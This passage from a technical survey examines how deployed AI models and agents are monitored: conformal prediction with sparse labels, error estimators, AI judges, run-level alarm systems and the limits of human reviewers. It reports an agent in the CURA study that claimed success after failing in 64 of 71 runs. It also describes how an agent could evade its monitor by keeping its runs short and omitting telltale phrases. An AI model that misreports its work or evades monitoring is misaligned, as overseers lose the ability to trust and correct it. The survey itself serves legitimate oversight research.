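where p is the smallest label probability at any turn. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the bound is 0.028 after 1,000 turns but 1.4 after 20, which is uninformative. A larger step size doesn't help much, because the bound can never fall below 1/(pT), or 0.5 for 20 turns.

Zhao and colleagues state the bound for every run, but their proof averages over which labels arrive, so it supports the bound only on average. In a session where no label arrives, nothing limits the number of misses. They also warn that coverage may be far from the target in short runs with rare feedback.

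In one test, the method predicted Amazon's share price but received the true price only 10% of the time. With a medium step size and a simple forecasting model, dividing by p raised coverage from 87.6% to 90.3%, but made the intervals almost three times as wide. The longest run of misses averaged 21 steps, which is longer than a whole session in the running example. When p is the same at every step, dividing by it has the same effect as a larger step size. In the results, the divided update matches the undivided one with a step ten times as large. The division corrects a bias only when some turns are more likely to get a label than others.

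The robot experiments combine escalation with random checks. A robot learns a task by imitating an expert and asks for help when its prediction intervals get too wide. The expert also gives feedback at a random 20% of steps, so the intervals can widen even if the robot never asks. In a simulation where the expert changed the goal, the share of steps with expert input rose from about 20% to 60%. The share stayed near 30% with an older method based on disagreement between several copies of the robot's controller. After the change, the robot's intervals missed the expert's action at most 40% of the time, compared with up to 100% for the older method. But each episode could last 100 steps, and an overseer would rarely check a fifth of those steps.

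A user with past data can also build expectations about the scores into the threshold updates. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes a method that moves the threshold in small steps where many scores are expected and in large steps where few are. It was tested on 2,400 attempts to locate a device inside three buildings, with labels for 50%, 30% or 10% of attempts depending on the building. The miss rate approached the 10% target, and the thresholds fitted the data better than those of the ordinary intermittent rule. The smallest label probability still limits the guarantee in the same way. At p = 0.1, the bound for 20 turns is at least 0.5, whatever expectations or constant step size the user chooses.

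### When the set determines what the human reveals

A reviewer given a shortlist may pick the right answer if it is there and otherwise reply only "none of these". The system can then detect every miss but receives the right answer only after a success. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a method for this situation that allows the data to change in any way, even in response to the system's earlier choices. The method picks at random from a fixed set of thresholds, with higher probabilities for those that have done well. After a success, the right answer shows how every threshold in the set would have done, but a miss shows only that all the stricter thresholds would have missed too.

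In tests with 50,000 images, the miss rate stayed close to the target even when the scores changed over time, but the sets were larger than those of a method that saw every label. The formal guarantee is very loose. For a 20-turn session with only five thresholds, one term of the bound on excess misses is already about 1.9, although the miss rate can't exceed 1.

*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) goes further and uses only whether each set succeeded or failed. The original adaptive rule can also work with this feedback, because its update depends only on whether the set missed. The newer methods mainly help keep the sets small. None of these methods helps with confident errors that nobody reviews, because they all rely on someone reporting every miss.

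*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. At each turn, its method either outputs a prediction set or gets the correct answer from a human, but never both, so its sets are never checked against correct answers. It queries the human at random, with probability T^(−1/3) at each turn in a run of T turns. The method uses each answer to score every threshold on a fixed list for that turn, then divides the scores by the query probability.

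Its expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where M is the number of thresholds on the list and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the method favours coverage over small sets. A turn on which it asks the human counts as a miss. The table uses six thresholds, as in some of the paper's experiments, and the highest possible β of 1.

| Turns in the run | Turns on which it asks | Loss in the bound | Guaranteed coverage |
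|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 (37%) | 1.35 | None |
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0.37 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 1,357 (3%) | 0.10 | 90% |

In a 20-turn session, a query rate of T^(−1/3) means asking the human at more than a third of the turns, and the constant in the bound is still so large that the guarantee is meaningless. Even the 90% in the last row is optimistic, because at β = 1 the method is not rewarded for keeping its sets small.

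The guarantee also requires that the questions and right answers don't depend on what the method does. A stream of unrelated questions can meet this condition, but an agent's session usually can't, because the human's answers change the rest of the session.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method as a safety monitor that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. The method requested about 5% of the labels and reached the same coverage as the adaptive rule, which used every label, with only somewhat larger sets. This is a good result for a stream of thousands of prompts, but the ordinary and rewritten prompts were in separate runs, so the test doesn't show how fast the method reacts when a stream switches between them.

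### Error estimators

If human labels are too rare, the overseer can train a second model to predict where the first one errs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses such an error estimator to raise alarms. The method uses labelled data to choose a cut-off, then tracks the share of cases whose predicted error is above it. The estimator's predictions can be quite inaccurate, as long as it can tell most high-error cases from most low-error ones.

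Suppose the estimator flags 8% of turns in the calibration data, with real errors making up 6% of all turns and correct answers flagged by mistake making up 2%. Later it flags 30% of turns. If mistaken flags still make up at most 2% of all turns, at least 28% of all turns must be errors. Any errors the estimator misses make the true error rate higher. The method subtracts a margin for chance variation from this lower bound and raises an alarm if the result is too high.

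The false alarm guarantee therefore assumes that mistaken flags don't become more common than they were in calibration. If the questions start to look harder but the model still answers them correctly, mistaken flags might rise to 24%, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim the assumption always holds exactly. In their tests on four datasets, mistaken flags were below 20% of all flags in calibration and almost always below 25% later, though in some cases they reached 40%.

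The assumption protects only against false alarms. If the model becomes confidently wrong in a way the estimator doesn't detect, the share of flagged turns stays at 8% and the method raises no alarm. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and its alarms came on average about 430 observations after the change began.

An estimator that passes a check before the session may no longer work at turn 15. It was trained on familiar kinds of error, and drift may bring new ones. If it also reads the same conversation as the model, a false statement at turn 4 can mislead both. In Hu and Su's experiments, unanimous wrong answers from other agents made models confidently wrong, which suggests that this danger is real, although the experiments didn't test error estimators.

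### AI judges with a few human labels

A language model that grades another model's answers can label every turn cheaply, but its grades may be biased. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues correct the bias with a small number of human labels.

Suppose an AI judge marks 20% of 1,000 answers as wrong. A human checks 100 other answers, chosen at random from the same period, and finds 40 errors. The judge marks only 20 of those 100 as wrong, so its rate is 20 points too low and the corrected estimate is 20% + 20% = 40%. The correction is right on average however bad the judge is, so the false alarm guarantee requires no assumption about the judge's quality, but it does require human labels from a random sample at every step. A step may cover many answers.

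A better judge makes the estimate less noisy, which allows an earlier alarm. If a human labels two of the 20 turns in a session and the judge's marks have a correlation of 0.8 with the real errors, the two labels are as informative as almost five labels without the judge, compared with about 2.6 at a correlation of 0.5. Both figures assume that the user weights the judge's marks optimally. Even five labels are too few to detect most jumps in the error rate in a 20-turn session.

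Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, one answer had a human label and the judge graded 15 others. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate since the start passed the limit at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. With a judge added, it came at about step 509 for the weakest judge and step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1. Adding a judge cut the delay by up to a third, but the alarm still came at least 170 steps after the error rate passed the limit, even though the permitted false alarm rate was 25%. In a separate test on images, a monitor with no human labels never raised an alarm.

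The doubly robust method of Qiao and colleagues applies a similar correction to prediction sets. At every turn, it starts with an estimate of the chance of a miss. At an audited turn, it adds the actual result minus the estimate, divided by p. If the estimate is 5% and p is 0.1, the miss signal is 0.05 at an unaudited turn, −0.45 after an audited success and 9.55 after an audited miss. The average is correct even if the estimate is poor, as long as the user knows p. When p was wrong, the coverage gap was 3 points, compared with 25 for weighting alone. However, a good estimate steadies the updates only for misses it can predict. After a confident error, the signal is 9.55 instead of the 10 that weighting alone would give, so the next sets are still likely to list every answer.

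Judges have a similar weakness if they share the model's mistakes. A judge that accepts the same false premise will mark the model's wrong answers as right, so its grades become less informative just as the error rate rises. The human labels still protect against false alarms, but the judge's grades then add noise, so the alarm may come later than it would with human labels alone. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the judge's weight, but they estimate that weight from the last 60 steps, and a session in the running example has only 20 turns.

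## Alarms on working agents: what the experiments found

Even when nobody labels the individual steps of an agent's run, the overseer often learns at the end whether the agent completed its task. For example, the overseer of a coding agent can check whether its patch passes the project's tests. Several systems from 2026 build alarms from such outcomes. They test the hypothesis that the current run will succeed, rather than whether the error rate is within a limit. In place of labels during the run, they use records of past runs, each marked as a success or a failure.

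This changes what counts as a false alarm. If an agent makes five mistakes, fixes them all and finishes the task, an alarm is correct for a test of the error rate but false under the new hypothesis. The new tests also don't look specifically for drift, since they should raise an alarm whether a run was bound to fail from the first step or went wrong at step 11.

### How E-valuator turns scores into an alarm

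*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts from a verifier, a second model that scores the agent's work after every step. The score usually estimates the chance that the run will succeed. Raising an alarm whenever this estimate drops below a fixed threshold, such as 1%, can produce a very high false alarm rate even if the estimates are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 runs get a score of 0.5% and the other 1,000 get a score of 50%. If the scores are calibrated, 495 runs in the first group succeed and 500 in the second. The alarm then goes off in 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half.

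E-valuator instead divides the likelihood of the scores so far in a failed run by their likelihood in a successful one. If the user knew both likelihoods exactly, this ratio would be a test martingale for the hypothesis that the run will succeed. By Ville's inequality, raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α would then give a false alarm rate of at most α.

In practice, the user has to estimate the ratio. For each step, E-valuator trains a simple classifier on past runs to predict failure from all the scores up to that step. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the predicted odds of failure divided by the odds of failure among past runs. Suppose 20% of past runs failed, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the classifier predicts a 50% chance of failure for the current run, or odds of 1 to 1, the ratio is 4. If 80% of past runs had failed, the same prediction would give a ratio of 0.25, because the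 current run would be less likely to fail than the average past run.

The betting test loses wealth while the model is still working well, and learning from past failures can fix this. Suppose that in the running example, failed sessions always get worse at turn 11 and successful ones never do. The scores from the first ten turns then look the same in both groups, so the ratio stays close to 1 until turn 11. With a verifier as accurate as a label, learning from past failures would raise the share of failing sessions that trigger an alarm by turn 20 from 30% to 64%.

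A weak verifier would undo this gain. If it flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the share of flagged turns rises only from 24% to 36% when the error rate jumps. The test would then need about 83 turns after the jump instead of 10.

### How many past runs the threshold needs

Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false alarm rate if the ratio is only an estimate. E-valuator therefore sets the threshold using successful runs that it did not use to train the classifiers. It records the peak ratio in each of these runs. A new successful run triggers a false alarm exactly when its peak exceeds the threshold, so a threshold higher than 90% of all such peaks gives a false alarm rate of 10%.

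Ding and colleagues' method for betting tests also uses the peaks of past runs, but it bounds the false alarm rate only on average over calibration sets. E-valuator, like KnowNo, also protects against an unlucky calibration set by guaranteeing that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of past runs, the false alarm rate is at most α. This requires a higher threshold. With 100 successful runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, E-valuator uses the 96th smallest peak, while the average guarantee would need only the 91st.

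The highest threshold that the data can supply is the largest of the n peaks. It is too low only if all n peaks happen to fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ. For n = 28 this is 5.2%, and for n = 29 it is 4.7%, so α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 require at least 29 successful runs. In general, the minimum is

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

which gives 299 runs for α = 0.01. With fewer runs, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

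These minimums count only the successful runs used to set the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues used half of the past runs to train the classifiers. With the same split, a user whose agent succeeds at 57% of its tasks would need about 100 past runs for α = 0.1 and about 1,050 for α = 0.01. The advantage, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out, is that the alarm can be much less conservative than with the fixed threshold of 1/α.

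### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of maths problems and three sets of questions on general knowledge, medicine and academic subjects. The agents were two tool-using systems and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifiers were fairly weak. They gave a successful run a better score than a failed one between 59% and 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

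E-valuator kept the false alarm rate within the limit on all six datasets. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches, with the limit set at 40%.

| Alarm rule | False alarm rate | Failed runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's stated chance of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
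| Verifier's score, threshold from past successful runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The rule in the second row also exceeded its limit on MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME. An anytime-valid guarantee can therefore fail in practice if the user has to estimate the ratio. The third rule uses the same threshold procedure as E-valuator but without the ratio. It has fewer false alarms, but that doesn't explain its low detection rate. If the user added random alarms until the rule's false alarm rate was also 31%, it would still flag only about 50% of failed runs.

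The savings from stopping flagged runs early were less impressive. On MATH, the agent kept 86% of its right answers while using 84% of the tokens. Running a random 84% of the questions and skipping the rest would do almost as well. On the best dataset, the agent kept up to 90% of its right answers with 80% of the tokens.

Many of the alarms on MATH also came right after the first step. In those cases, the verifier had probably detected a question that the agent would get wrong. That is useful, but a score from the first step can't show that the agent became less reliable during the run.

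### Agents that report success after failing

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent reports its own failures, which would be the simplest way to detect them. The agent, built on the model Qwen3.7-Plus, attempted 361 desktop computer tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and failed 71. It ended 64 of the failed runs by claiming success. It had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls.

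This may be partly due to the agent's instructions, which were to declare failure only for unrecoverable errors and not to question an earlier check of whether the task was possible. In four runs, the agent correctly reasoned that the task was impossible and then deferred to the earlier check. A weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks, although its claims of success were right only 45% of the time.

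The stronger agent's claims were right 88% of the time in runs of up to ten steps, but only 41% in runs of more than fifty. Harder tasks take longer, so the difference doesn't prove that the agent got worse during a run.

CURA instead monitors the agent's behaviour. At every step it combines six signals, including the number of tokens, phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning, and how much the next screen differs from a simple model's prediction, then adds up the combined scores with CUSUM. As in E-valuator, the alarm threshold is set from past successful runs and keeps the false alarm rate within the permitted limit with 95% probability.

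The table compares CURA with two simpler alarms, one that applies CUSUM to the token count alone and one that goes off after a fixed number of steps. The lead is the median number of steps between CURA's alarm and the end of the run.

| Permitted false alarm rate | CURA: actual false alarm rate | CURA: failures detected | CURA: lead | Token count: failures detected | Step count: failures detected |
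|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps | 38% | 47% |

Lowering the threshold can't delay an alarm, but the lead still shrinks from row to row because CURA catches the additional failures closer to the end of the run. These figures come from the same successful runs that set the thresholds. On held-out runs with a permitted false alarm rate of 10%, CURA detected 41% of failures, and its actual false alarm rate was 5.6%.

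A lead of 31 steps gives a human time to act, but much of this performance comes from the tendency of failed runs to be long. At a permitted rate of 10%, raising an alarm on every run that reached step 40 detected 24 failures, compared with CURA's 30. The token count ranked finished runs by risk nearly as well as CURA did. A failed run had a higher token count than a successful one 80% of the time and a higher CURA score 83% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. CURA's advantage is clearer at a permitted rate of 20%, where it detected 43 failures, compared with 33 for the step count and 27 for the token count.

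CURA mostly missed short failures in which the agent behaved normally and then wrongly claimed success. At a permitted rate of 10%, it detected 17 of the 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the web browser and none of the 5 in the media player and word processor. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on false assumptions about the required style. Its behaviour looked the same as when it received the right content and succeeded.

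*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes another alarm that learns only from healthy runs. It predicts each step from the earlier ones and tracks the prediction errors for the text, the model's uncertainty and the actions separately, because averaging them could hide a change in just one. This alarm too can miss quiet failures, because it detects only changes in behaviour.

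### Calling a stronger model when the alarm goes off

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether intervening after an alarm can save a run. They reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks with Claude Opus 5 as a supervisor and the alarm threshold set to allow a 20% false alarm rate. When the alarm went off, the supervisor read the recent steps and either wrote a short correction or ordered a new plan. The alarm went off in 38 reruns, and the agent completed 23 of the 70 tasks. In a second set of reruns, Opus 5 replaced the agent's planner on every task from the start, and the agent again completed 23.

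The alarm achieved as much while calling the stronger model on about half of the runs. But the experiment doesn't establish how much the alarm's timing contributed, because the two versions gave the agent different kinds of help and Kumar and colleagues did not test the supervisor at random moments. They also note that 13 of the changed outcomes in each version are consistent with ordinary variation between reruns.

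A real overseer also doesn't know in advance which runs will fail, and the same threshold flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs. When Kumar and colleagues reran these tasks with the supervisor, 8 failed, 2 of them without any intervention. The net gain was 15 tasks, from 290 to 305.

Stopping flagged runs would have been worse. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it would have saved 28% of the output tokens but reduced the share of solved tasks from 80% to 72%. Stopping makes more sense when most runs fail. *Learn then Bet* (2026) tested a monitor on a small coding agent that solved only 18.3% of its tasks. Stopping flagged runs saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of correct outputs among the remaining runs to 21.6%, with a false alarm rate of 13.6%. These figures imply that the monitor stopped about 30% of the runs that would have failed.

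### Allowing for drift between past and current runs

E-valuator and CURA both assume that new successful runs resemble past ones. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planner without resetting the threshold, CURA's false alarm rate tripled. Any change to the agent may therefore require a new set of successful runs.

In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) try to include such differences in the guarantee. Their method gives each step a risk score s between 0 and 1 and combines the scores into 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, so small risks accumulate. Twenty steps that each score 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. The system accepts a run if its combined score is below a threshold and otherwise intervenes, for example by searching again or asking a human. The method sets the threshold from past runs so that accepted failures make up at most a share α of all runs.

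If current runs differ from past ones, the limit rises from α to α + L × W. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the features of past runs would have to move to match those of current runs. L is the largest change in risk per unit of distance. For example, if L is 0.2 and W is 0.5, a limit of 8% rises to 18%.

The user has to estimate both W and L, and both estimates can be too low. Opoku and Banahene replace W with the distance between the average features of past and current runs. That distance is never larger than W and can be zero for two very different populations with the same average. They estimate L from past runs, so the estimate can't account for how much risk a new kind of failure would add.

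Even so, the estimated allowance was too large to be useful. In a simulation where tools and searches became less reliable, its median was 0.675, including a margin for the limited amount of past data. Added to the target of 0.08, it would permit accepted failures in about three quarters of runs. Only 0.3% of runs were accepted failures, but the system intervened in 97.7% of runs.

The target is also easy to misread because it counts accepted failures as a share of all runs, including those where the system intervened. In another test, accepted failures made up 5.5% of runs, which met the 8% target. But the system accepted only 13.6% of runs, so about 40% of the accepted runs contained a failure. The agent in that test searched real text but used simple deterministic tools instead of a commercial language model. The other experiments didn't use a commercial model either, so the experiments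 provide little evidence about real agents.

### The condition behind ToolChain-CRC's running alarm

ToolChain-CRC also has an alarm that can go off before the run ends. At each step, it multiplies a running total by

exp(η(R − α) − ψ),

where R is the risk at that step, η is the size of the bet and ψ is a correction chosen before the step. As in the betting test, an alarm at 1/δ has a false alarm rate of at most δ if the expected multiplier is never above 1, whatever has happened so far in the run. With a correction of η²/8, this holds as long as the expected risk at every step is at most α.

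An overseer can't verify this condition from past data, because it concerns the expected risk after each particular history, and a long history rarely occurs twice. A low average risk doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. Suppose 5% of steps come right after a failed search, and the risk is 50% at those steps and 2.6% at the rest. The average is about 5%, below the target of 8%, but the condition doesn't hold after any failed search.

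The betting test for error rates relies on a similar condition, but that condition is the hypothesis it tests, so an alarm after a risky step is correct. Relying on the condition becomes a problem when the overseer wants few alarms in runs that will succeed. An agent may recover from a failed search and complete its task, and the formula doesn't limit alarms in such runs. Calibrating on whole runs doesn't supply the condition either, since it limits only the average loss over runs. E-valuator avoids the problem by measuring how high its evidence rises in past successful runs.

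The alarm also needs the realised risk at each step, meaning whether the step failed. Opoku and Banahene note that the raw score is available during the run but the audited label only later. If the system uses the score instead, the guarantee applies to the scores, and a step that fails with a low score adds no evidence of a problem.

### Why reliable steps don't add up to a reliable run

Confidences can be calibrated for single steps (step-level calibration) or for whole runs (run-level calibration). As the coin-flip example showed, multiplying calibrated step confidences can give the wrong probability for the run. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship:

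chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the product is 81%, but with a correlation of 0.5 the true figure is 85.5%.

The range of possible success rates for a whole run is much wider when runs are longer. When each of 20 steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 12% if the steps are independent, 90% if all the errors fall in the same tenth of runs, and zero if every run contains at least one error. An overseer who knows only the error rate per step can't tell which case applies.

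Even a correct probability that all 20 steps are right may differ from the probability that the run succeeds, because an agent can retry a failed step and still succeed. The reverse happened in CURA's document-editing task, where each step followed the plan but the run failed. One could instead count a step as right if the run can still succeed after it. A run would then succeed exactly when every step was right, but nobody can observe these labels during the run.

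A monitor can avoid combining steps by estimating the run's chance of success directly, as E-valuator's classifiers do. Lin and colleagues argue that such estimates should be calibrated separately at each point in the run. Suppose an agent estimates a 70% chance of success at both step 5 and step 40, but 80% of the runs that reach step 5 succeed and only 60% of those that reach step 40 do. The pooled estimates can look perfectly calibrated even though the agent is overconfident late in the run. In their experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, pooling hid this late overconfidence. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

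*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for phone agents whose guarantee applies to single actions. A model scores the risk of each tap or text entry before the agent carries it out. If the score is above a threshold, a second model decides whether to stop, reconsider or ask the user. The threshold keeps the harmful actions that the agent carries out below a chosen share of all proposed actions, assuming that these are exchangeable with the calibration actions. If the limit is 5% and actions are independent, up to 64% of 20-step runs could still contain a harmful action.

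The evidence that CORA makes agents safer is weak. The harm rate was 2.4% on 1,075 held-out actions, below the 5% target, but 5.7% in another test with the same threshold. On a benchmark of 150 harmful tasks, the rate was 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for the phone agent AutoGLM without CORA. Feng and colleagues report a much higher "goal achievement rate" for CORA, but they define it as the share of steps carried out, so it doesn't measure whether the agent reached its goal. On another benchmark, CORA flagged 54% of the safe cases.

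### What a limit on false alarms leaves open

As with the betting tests, a limit on false alarms doesn't ensure that failures trigger an alarm. An alarm that goes off at random in 10% of runs would meet the same 10% limit as E-valuator or CURA, but it would detect only 10% of failures.

The detection rate has to be estimated from failed runs in experiments, and these are often scarce. CURA detected 30 of 71 failures, which is consistent with a true rate between about 31% and 54%. Of the 312 runs without an alarm, 41 (13%) failed, compared with 20% of all runs.

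Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two hypotheses and limit missed failures instead. By the same calculation, the user needs at least 29 past failed runs to ensure with 95% confidence that the alarm misses at most 10% of failures. The false alarm rate then has no limit, and with a weak verifier most successful runs might trigger the alarm. The guarantee also requires future failures to resemble past ones, which is doubtful if drift produces new kinds of error.

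CURA's limit on false alarms doesn't need that assumption because the threshold depends only on successful runs. For the same reason, the guarantee would still hold if CURA detected no failures at all. Kumar and colleagues tested an agent that wasn't trying to avoid the monitor. They warn that an agent with a reason to avoid it could use fewer tokens, keep its runs short and leave out telltale phrases, and they advise developers never to train an agent against its own monitor.

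## What human reviewers need from the signal

When an alarm goes off, the reviewer wants to know how likely the run is to be failing. To work this out, the reviewer needs the false alarm rate, the share of failures the alarm catches, and how common failures are. The false alarm rate isn't enough on its own because it covers only runs that succeed.

### How many alarms are true

At a permitted false alarm rate of 10%, CURA caught 42.3% of failures and raised a false alarm in 6.6% of successful runs. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, so about 30 of the 49 alarms (61%) were true.

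Now suppose a better agent fails in only 2% of its runs, and the alarm works as well as before. In 1,000 runs, it catches about 8 of the 20 failures and goes off in about 65 of the 980 successful runs. Only 12% of the alarms are true, so the reviewer finds nothing wrong seven times out of eight. The table repeats the calculation for all three of CURA's settings, using the false alarm rates that Kumar and colleagues measured.

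| Permitted false alarm rate | Failures detected | True alarms if 71 of 361 runs fail | True alarms if 2% of runs fail | Alarms per 1,000 runs if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 74% | 19% | 29 |
| 10% | 42% | 61% | 12% | 73 |
| 20% | 61% | 48% | 7% | 168 |

Whether it is acceptable for only 12% of alarms to be real failures depends on how much harm a failure does. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the reviewer spends almost an hour and a half for every failure found. That time is easy to justify if the agent moves money, but hard to justify if it drafts meeting notes.

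If 2% of runs fail, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.9% for half of the alarms to be true, even if the alarm still caught 42% of failures. Guaranteeing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 350 past successful runs, according to the earlier formula for E-valuator's threshold. A stricter threshold would also catch fewer failures, so the false alarm rate would have to be even lower.

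The supplier of an alarm system can't promise what share of its alarms will be true without knowing how often the model fails in the buyer's use. The buyer has to estimate that rate from randomly chosen runs, since escalated cases are a biased sample.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A true alarm prevents harm only if

detection delay + wait for a reviewer + review time < time from the fault to the irreversible action.

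Suppose each turn of the running example takes one minute, and the agent emails a customer seven minutes after the model gets worse. If the alarm takes four minutes to go off, a reviewer has three minutes to stop the email. A ten-minute review would finish too late even if it started at once.

CURA's median lead of 31 steps is long by comparison, about ten minutes at 20 seconds per step. But half of the detected failures had a shorter lead. Kumar and colleagues also measured the lead to the end of the run, and an agent may delete a file long before then. The lead before the first irreversible action would be a better measure for reviewers.

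The alarm can also pause the agent, so that the reviewer has time to intervene before it acts again. But every false alarm then interrupts a run that was going well. As a compromise, the agent can keep working but hold any irreversible actions until someone has reviewed them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back actions it has prepared.

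### When many sessions drift at once

The wait for a reviewer can grow very quickly. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = P / (cμ − λ),

where c is the number of reviewers, μ is how many alarms each can handle per hour, λ is how many arrive per hour, and P is the chance that a new alarm has to wait at all.

Suppose two reviewers each need ten minutes per alarm on average, so together they can handle 12 per hour. If 6 alarms arrive per hour, P is one third and the average wait is 3.3 minutes. At 10.8 per hour, P is 0.85 and the average wait is 43 minutes, so an 80% increase in alarms makes the wait about 13 times as long.

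The formula assumes that alarms arrive independently at a steady rate, which is wrong when sessions share a cause of failure. Suppose a faulty software update makes the model worse in 50 sessions that all reach turn 11 at the same time. CUSUM with a threshold of 40 would raise an alarm in about 32 of them over the next ten minutes. The reviewers can finish about two reviews in that time, so most of the sessions would end before anyone looked at them. If each alarm pauses its session, the last one would wait about two and a half hours for review.

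If ten of 50 sessions raise alarms at once, reviewers would do better to treat the alarms as one incident. If false alarms are independent and occur in 5% of healthy sessions, the chance of ten or more among 50 healthy sessions is about 1 in 6,000. Ten alarms at once therefore strongly suggest a shared cause, and the sensible first step is to pause all 50 sessions and look for it. Someone has to write this rule down beforehand, because a reviewer who reviews alarms one at a time may not notice the pattern.

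*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) studies how an escalation threshold should respond to drift and a queue. In the paper's model, the system should escalate a task only if the expected cost of an error is at least the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying everyone else in the queue. The system should therefore escalate less as the queue grows. It should escalate more when the AI model gets worse, as long as the extra cost of errors outweighs the extra congestion.

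Wang and Rachev simulated a content moderation service with ten tasks per minute and five reviewers. The best fixed threshold led to severe errors in 40.9% of cases. A threshold that responded only to the queue reduced this to 4.7%, and one that also responded to drift reduced it to 2.5%. Total costs barely changed in the last step, so most of the reduction in costs came from responding to the queue. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper gives the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 tasks per minute, but five reviewers at the stated speed of 1.2 tasks per minute each can handle only 6. The simulated system also had immediate information about when drift began, which an overseer would have to find out.

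Wang and Rachev also prove that no threshold can help if the reviews needed for safety exceed the reviewers' capacity on average. Even below that limit, reviewers can miss deadlines. Suppose they can handle 6 tasks per minute, and safety requires 3 reviews per minute in normal times and 8 during drift. If drift occurs a fifth of the time, the average load is only 4 reviews per minute. But after an hour of drift, 120 tasks are waiting, and a new one waits about 20 minutes.

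A system needs a default for when it escalates more cases than reviewers can handle. *SARC* lists four options: add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, block the type of action being escalated, or refuse any action that nobody has approved. Escalating fewer cases is the cheapest, but during drift it removes oversight when it is most needed.

### Tired and hurried reviewers

So far, we have assumed that reviewers work at a constant speed and make no mistakes. In practice, a long queue can change how carefully they work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who weigh the benefit of each check against the delay it causes, and finds that they check fewer AI outputs as the queue grows. A heavier workload can therefore lower the quality of review even if no one intends it to.

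Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of reviewer fatigue on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews. The chance of a correct decision then falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%. With a reviewer who made no mistakes for the first 50 reviews, the best escalation rate was 72%.

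Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, and knows of no study that has measured such a curve for people reviewing agents' actions. Real reviewers also take breaks. But the simulation shows that sending more cases to a human can make a system less safe, even if the extra reviews cost nothing.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of harmless actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% of them still stopped it every time after 50, and began to fail only after about 100. Attackers use a similar tactic in computer security, flooding analysts with alerts to hide an intrusion.

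Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a true alarm. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one rated 87 of the 125 actions as safe, while the cautious one rated only 45 as safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less than this. A company should settle what counts as a failure before it calculates the share of true alarms.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests measuring reviewers' performance by planting known errors among the cases they see. It also recommends tracking how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule the agent. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 56% and 94%, so a handful of planted errors is too few for a useful estimate. When only 12% of alarms are true, planted errors also give reviewers regular practice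 at finding something wrong.

### Why a miss rate is not an escalation rate

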